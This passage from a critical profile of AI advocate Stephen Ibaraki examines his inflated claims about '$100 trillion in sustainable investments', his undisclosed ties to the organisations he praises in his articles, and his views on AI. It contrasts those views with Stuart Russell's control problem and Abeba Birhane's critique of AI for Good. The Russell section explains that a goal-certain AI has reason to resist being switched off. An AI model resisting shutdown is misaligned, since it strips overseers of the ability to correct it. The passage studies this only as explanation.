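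His work for the Canadian programme appears to be over. The government has chosen both groups of funds, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry in charge, is no longer taking applications. A C$1 billion successor, with funding from 2026–27, replaces the inclusive growth stream with one for emerging fund managers. His profile shows no dated activity for the Roundtable's festival after March 2019 or for the World Food Programme's council after February 2020, so neither belongs in a list of his current roles without newer evidence.

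### Where the $100 trillion comes from

The largest number in Ibaraki's biographies took shape within about a year.

| Date of the text | Engagements | Money |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 100+ in 2019 | $10 trillion in sustainable investments |
| April 2020 | 300+ | $90+ trillion in "disruptive innovation investments" and $10+ trillion in sustainable investments |
| August 2020 | 300+ a year | $100+ trillion in sustainable investments |
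| About 2025 | 5,000+ a year | $100 trillion in sustainable investments |
| 2026 | 6,000+ a year | $100 trillion |

The first three rows come from texts on the CIPS fellow page, the fourth from his Terrapinn biography and the last from Microsoft's directory. His ITU biography, which is undated but appears to be from before July 2020, also includes the $10 trillion figure.

None of the texts shows how the totals were calculated, but they probably came from figures for two organizations' member companies. The November 2019 text illustrates its $10 trillion with a list of events at which Ibaraki appeared, starting with YPO's annual conference, and notes that YPO members' companies have $9 trillion in annual revenue. The $90 trillion of April 2020 is close to the $92.7 trillion in assets that the Roundtable's member companies managed. By August someone had apparently added the two and called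 the entire sum sustainable investment.

Revenue and assets under management can't sensibly be added together. Revenue is what companies take in from customers over a year, and most of it goes on wages, supplies and taxes. Assets under management are the savings and investments a finance company manages at a given time, and they mostly belong to its clients. There is also no reason to call the whole total sustainable, since it would include ordinary pension funds, government bonds and shares in oil companies. The same dollar can also be counted twice if one company manages a fund and another holds its securities.

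Ibaraki helps decide how REDDS invests, and REDDS manages less than $25 million. The $100 trillion figure is at least four million times as large. On the Canadian committee, he helped recommend where up to C$50 million should go, and others made the final choice. At the Roundtable, he advised executives whose companies managed trillions for their clients, but he had no authority over that money. His connection to the YPO revenue is even weaker, because that revenue belongs to the companies of all the network's members, including those who never heard him speak. For comparison, in 2021, a record period for the industry worldwide, venture investment in Canada totalled C$15.1 billion, according to the Government of Canada.

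An adviser can still influence money that he doesn't control. If a bank had moved $1 billion into clean energy after a council meeting, Ibaraki could fairly claim some part in it. Such a claim needs a named decision and an amount, and his profiles include neither. An older biography at the Terasaki Institute, a biomedical research centre, is more carefully worded. It describes his council as serving chief executives "representing US $92.7 Trillion in managed assets", which attributes the assets to the executives. The Garibay Institute, by contrast, writes that he has "shaped over $100 trillion in sustainable investments".

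The number of people he is said to work with has grown in a similar way. Microsoft's directory mentions "daily million+ CEOs, Investors, Scientists", and the fellow page describes him as "working daily" with that many. A million people a day is nearly twelve every second, so the figure can only describe the combined membership of networks he belongs to. His 6,000 engagements a year average more than 16 a day. The fellow page calls them "too numerous to track" and does not explain what counts as an engagement.

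The audience for AI for Good went from 300 million "via media" in June 2017 to "a billion plus" in July 2020 and more than 3 billion by April 2023. Terrapinn's biography of Ibaraki applies the last figure to him, saying "his efforts reach over 3 billion globally".

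## His interviews, articles and views on AI

Ibaraki has mostly published interviews with other people, so readers have to piece together his own view of AI from short talks, a few articles and the questions he asks researchers.

### The interviews

Ibaraki's profile on the CIPS website credits him with more than 1,000 interviews since the 1980s. CIPS published them first, followed by the ACM in 2011 and IFIP in 2012. Since July 2020 he has also produced video interviews published with the engineering society IEEE. He donates the time, money and hosting. His guests around 2020 included John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet; Roger Penrose, who won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics; and David Beasley, then head of the World Food Programme, which won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize.

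In *ACM Interviews*, Limoncelli (2016) describes the interview series as a former guest. The ACM posted his hour-long audio interview with a written summary. The earlier guests he lists include Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. His description of Ibaraki closely follows the official profile, so his account is better evidence of the format than of the series' history.

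Ibaraki's 2015 interview with Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, is a good example of how he works. IT World Canada's *Top researcher Pedro Domingos on leading his team to win the top AI prize* contains long extracts from the interview, with 18 questions. Domingos and his student Abe Friesen had just won a major conference prize for RDIS, an algorithm that searches for the best settings of many variables at once, such as those that define an aircraft's shape. It splits a problem into parts with fewer variables, solves each part and combines the answers. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so splitting the problem can greatly reduce the search.

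Ibaraki asks Domingos what optimisation is, then where the idea came from, how well it performs and who could use it. He also asks about limitations, and Domingos replies that the method is no "silver bullet" and helps only when a problem can be divided.

But Ibaraki rarely presses Domingos. In his introduction he writes that RDIS performed tasks between 100,000 and 10 billion times "more accurately" than earlier methods. Domingos calls its performance "the magical part" but gives no figure, and Ibaraki doesn't ask which tasks or rival methods the claim in the introduction refers to. He then asks four questions in a row inviting Domingos to name the "big questions" in machine learning, AI, big data and deep learning. None of the interview's 18 questions is about bias, privacy, lost jobs, misuse or the control of powerful systems, even though Ibaraki asks whether AI could be a turning point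 in history. The full recording may have covered some of these topics. The published interview explains Domingos's work clearly to programmers and managers but does little to test it.

Ibaraki also draws on his interviews in his other work. Domingos gave the 2015 briefing that Ibaraki arranged for the technology heads of UN agencies. In a February 2021 article, Ibaraki refers readers to his interviews with nine people.

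### Articles for IT World Canada and Forbes

Ibaraki's blog for the trade site IT World Canada ran from at least 2015 to March 2021. He often wrote about organisations he was involved in. *Three global initiatives accelerating the face of AI* covers AI for Good, the UN focus group on AI for health and AI Pioneers, an invitation-only forum for executives. He held a post in all three. In 2019 he wrote that a Microsoft executive's keynote at AI for Good offered a "compelling vision". At the time he held a Microsoft award and described himself as a founder of the summit.

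The clearest case is IT World Canada's *What you need for responsible leadership and innovation in 2021*. Ibaraki offers five organisations or groups of organisations as models for other companies:

- the chief executives' network YPO, where he chaired an advisory board;
- The Knowledge Pledge, which matches experts with social projects and had made him a founding adviser two months earlier;
- a Californian chief executives' alliance that he had been advising since July 2020;
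- the World Food Programme, whose innovation council he had joined in 2018;
- DTGO, a Thai property company with which his profile lists no connection.

He mentions unpaid work for more than 100 programmes but not these posts. He also praises software from DarwinAI, in which REDDS had invested the year before. The note under the article identifies Ibaraki as chairman of REDDS, but neither the note nor the article mentions the investment. Readers would need to know about it because his fund could make money if the product he was recommending succeeded.

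He began writing for Forbes in July 2018, when the AI publication Cognitive World, which ran its pieces on the Forbes site, made him a columnist. By December 2020 he had his own contributor page there. Forbes contributors are outside writers, so "in Forbes" on his profiles does not mean the magazine's reporters wrote or investigated the story.

The CIPS profile lists 22 of these articles, dated from 30 December 2021 to 17 January 2023. Ten concern organisations he has ties to. Three of these are about Microsoft competitions, and Microsoft gives him awards. Another three are about the president or prizewinners of the ACM, where he chaired a committee, and four are about prizewinners of the IEEE, which carries his videos. Nineteen of the 22 titles contain the word "top". Many of the people he covers are distinguished, such as Jack Dongarra, who won the Turing Award for 2021, but the titles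 read as celebration by someone inside these organisations, and none suggests a critical article.

### AI as a tool for development

Ibaraki's most consistent argument is that AI can help meet the Sustainable Development Goals. He made it on 11 October 2017, at the joint UN committee meeting in New York. According to the UN press summary, which Smart Cities Library reposted as *Entrepreneur Urges Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Benefit of All*, he told delegates that AI could process data on health, commerce, communications and transport, and that stakeholders had to work together so that everyone would benefit. He had given a similar list in Tunisia a year before.

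Another speaker at the meeting called for "proactive policies" to share the gains, in a statement that the United Nations published. In the summary of his remarks, Ibaraki asks for cooperation but does not name a law, a budget or a body that should act.

From 2019 he put more emphasis on the speed of change. That August he told the Dutch magazine AG Connect that "hyper-automation" and "hyper-innovation" had never before come together, and compared the result to a digital tsunami. In a podcast interview in May 2020, he advised thinking in cycles of ten months instead of years. The idea is that machines are taking over more tasks while new inventions arrive faster, so each change leaves less time to prepare for the next.

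This can become promotional. Publicity for his talks in April 2020 warned that "the next six months" would decide the future of the world, and publicity for another talk in August used the same words, which moved the deadline four months later. Neither text gives a way to check the prediction.

### Responsible AI

Ibaraki's fullest statement on the duties of companies is the February 2021 article. It followed a December 2020 Forbes piece, *Responsible AI Programs To Follow And Implement*, whose title has the same message. Ibaraki wrote that by then more than 300 sets of principles, frameworks, policies and regulatory initiatives for AI existed. He thought the remaining difficulty was putting them into practice, and that companies would learn best by copying good examples.

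His long checklist for managers includes fairness, privacy, explainability, liability, human control over automated decisions, and "contestability", meaning that people can challenge decisions machines make about them. He does not rank these or discuss what to do when they conflict, for instance when the most accurate system is the hardest to explain.

Ibaraki asked Ashley Casovan, who ran the non-profit AI Global, about oversight. She told him that private certification can arrive sooner than government regulation and add to it. She cited two existing programs as models: LEED, which rates green buildings, and UL, which tests products for safety. He also welcomed a World Economic Forum alliance, co-led by the head of IBM, that planned a certification mark for responsible AI.

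In December 2021 he wrote for Forbes about UNESCO's work on AI ethics, a month after its member states adopted a recommendation on the subject. The title, *UNESCO AI Ethics Impacting 2022 Global Startups And Humanity's Billions*, presents that work as having wide influence. The recommendation does not legally bind states or companies.

### What he has said since 2025

His recent statements on advanced AI are available mainly in short summaries that YPO published with its conference videos. The summaries are in the host's words and advertise the talks, so they show his themes better than his exact reasoning.

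In YPO's *EDGE 2025*, a video of just over three minutes, Ibaraki forecasts an "inflection point" within five years as AI, quantum computing, supercomputers and biomedicine advance together. He expects innovation at a "double exponential" rate, meaning that the pace of growth itself rises exponentially. The summary lists personalised medicine among the opportunities, and autonomous weapons and "AI takeover" among the risks. It also cites warnings from leading experts that regulation and ethical frameworks are needed, naming two of them as "Elias Susco" and "Jeff Hinton", presumably misspellings of Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

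By 2025 Ibaraki was telling chief executives about loss of control over AI, a subject that hardly appears in his earlier writing. He also passed on a call for regulation. The summary does not include what kind of regulation he would support or how likely he thinks an AI takeover is.

He spoke several times at YPO's 2026 conference in Sydney. He moderated a discussion among three AI business leaders about moving projects from trials into everyday use, according to YPO's *EDGE 2026 Day 1* (2026). In YPO's *Stephen Ibaraki (Part 1): The Unicorn Myth Exposed* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a bubble, a question in which he has an interest as a venture investor. He calls AI a flywheel, in which better chips and tools make it more capable and it then spreads to more industries. This argument doesn't address the financial worry, because investors can overpay for technology that works.

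The companion talk, YPO's *Stephen Ibaraki (Part 2): AGI Might Be Already Here* (2026), comes closest to stating his current position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Ibaraki argues that it will not arrive at a single moment. He says that systems are already moving along a spectrum, and that people keep changing what they count as "general" as the systems improve. After weighing risks and benefits, he is optimistic, arguing that several technologies together may bring greater abundance if leaders stay informed and adapt. He advises staying curious and running experiments.

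The spectrum reasonably describes how AI's abilities have grown, but it does not resolve the safety question. Abilities that rise gradually can still pass a point where people cannot correct a system, and a company learns little about where that point lies by experimenting with AI tools.

The 2021 article and the summaries of his 2025 and 2026 talks do not discuss alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, or explain how to keep a highly capable system under human control. "Human control" on the 2021 checklist refers to automated decisions in business. His opinion of alignment research is therefore unknown, and his optimism does not show that he dismisses it.

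### Russell and the control problem

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley researcher who spoke at the first summit, starts from the question of how to control AI, which Ibaraki leaves open. At the second summit, in 2018, Russell said that anyone building something more intelligent than humans must know how to control it, according to ITU's *How the responsible use of AI will determine its impact*.

In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he proposes a technical way of doing so called "assistance games", in which a machine has to further human preferences without knowing exactly what they are. A machine certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from reaching the goal. A machine that is unsure can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something unwanted. It therefore defers to people, leaves alone the parts of the world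 it is unsure about and lets itself be turned off. The proposal describes mathematically how a machine should behave, and building large systems that behave this way is a further problem.

Russell also thinks companies cannot solve the problem with good intentions. In The Trajectory's *Stuart Russell*, a podcast interview, he compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by going faster whatever the others do, though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. He wants governments to set red lines they can enforce. In New Delhi in February 2026, he again called for joint government action and said the race risked wiping out humanity, according to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* (2026).

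### Birhane's keynote and the ITU's reply

Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, objects to the summit itself. In her keynote there on 8 July 2025, she discussed AI for social good as a new form of "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems. According to Digital Watch's summary, she argued that algorithms consistently harm marginalised communities and gave welfare allocation systems as a main example.

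Birhane says the organisers approached her two hours before the talk, though they had received her slides a week earlier. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that they had her remove references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and change "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also dropped a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally shared data. She refused to remove one that read "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers first told her to withdraw, then let her speak with that slide.

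The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. Coda Story, which published the reply, noted that the agency did not deny asking for cuts. Birhane has posted the slides from before and after the changes. Only her account supports the details of the conversation, but there is strong evidence that organisers had her cut material from the talk.

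More broadly, she charges that companies decide what counts as "good". She counted 82 speakers on the main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. Industry was the largest group but not a majority. The count covers only the main stage, but it does show how few independent critics had the most prominent platform. There is no sign that Ibaraki had any part in the 2025 dispute, but his 2019 article on Microsoft's keynote gives corporate speakers the sort of attention she objects to.

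### Useful applications, voluntary rules and meetings

Ibaraki's best evidence that AI can do good comes from start-ups of the kind he judges. In 2020 the summit's Innovation Factory drew more than 200 entries from 60 countries, and 36 entrants pitched. The four winners worked on waste management, air quality, child malnutrition and agriculture. Success in any of these would matter, but none would reduce the risk of autonomous weapons or an AI takeover, both of which appear in the summary of his 2025 talk. Russell has the better argument about those risks, because finding good uses for AI is a separate problem from controlling it.

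Birhane also doubts the benefits. She told Goudarzi that energy and water use, data taken without consent and badly paid labour make it hard to see generative AI as a net gain. She wants organisers to measure improvements in people's lives instead of attendance and the number of apps. The contest figures don't meet that standard because they are totals of entries, not of people helped. She accepts that small systems built for a specific purpose and controlled by small communities might do some good. Some of the start-ups Ibaraki supports could fit that description, so he and Birhane disagree less about applications than about companies.

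They disagree more sharply about voluntary rules. More than 300 principles and initiatives existed when Ibaraki wrote in 2021, but four years later Birhane still complained of "almost no enforcement mechanisms". She said that even a toaster has to pass stricter checks before it goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act was in force by then, though most of its duties did not yet apply. Certification is a stronger idea than a list of principles, because a certifier can refuse its mark. But the mark matters only if customers, insurers or regulators insist on it. Ibaraki does not say in his article who would do that for AI, or answer Russell's point that a developer who keeps a burdensome promise may fall behind one who doesn't.

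The record is more favourable to Ibaraki on the value of meetings. Russell himself told the ITU in 2018 that gatherings like the summit made him optimistic about a "real awakening". ITU (2025) reported that the 2025 summit and a parallel UN event drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. In July 2026 leaders from more than 160 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ended the day before that year's summit opened. Bogdan-Martin (2026), who heads the ITU, said in *Together for AI for Good* that the agency and UNESCO had coordinated the dialogue. The ITU's years of hosting AI events probably helped qualify it for that job.

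Governments created this dialogue through the UN General Assembly, so the summit contributed to it at most indirectly. Talks among 160 countries do not by themselves oblige developers to do anything. Russell was still asking governments to act together almost nine years after he spoke at the first summit.

Who takes part is also in dispute. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (July 2026), a group of individuals and civil society organisations welcomed the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission and its work on international dialogue, but pressed for civil society to have a meaningful role.
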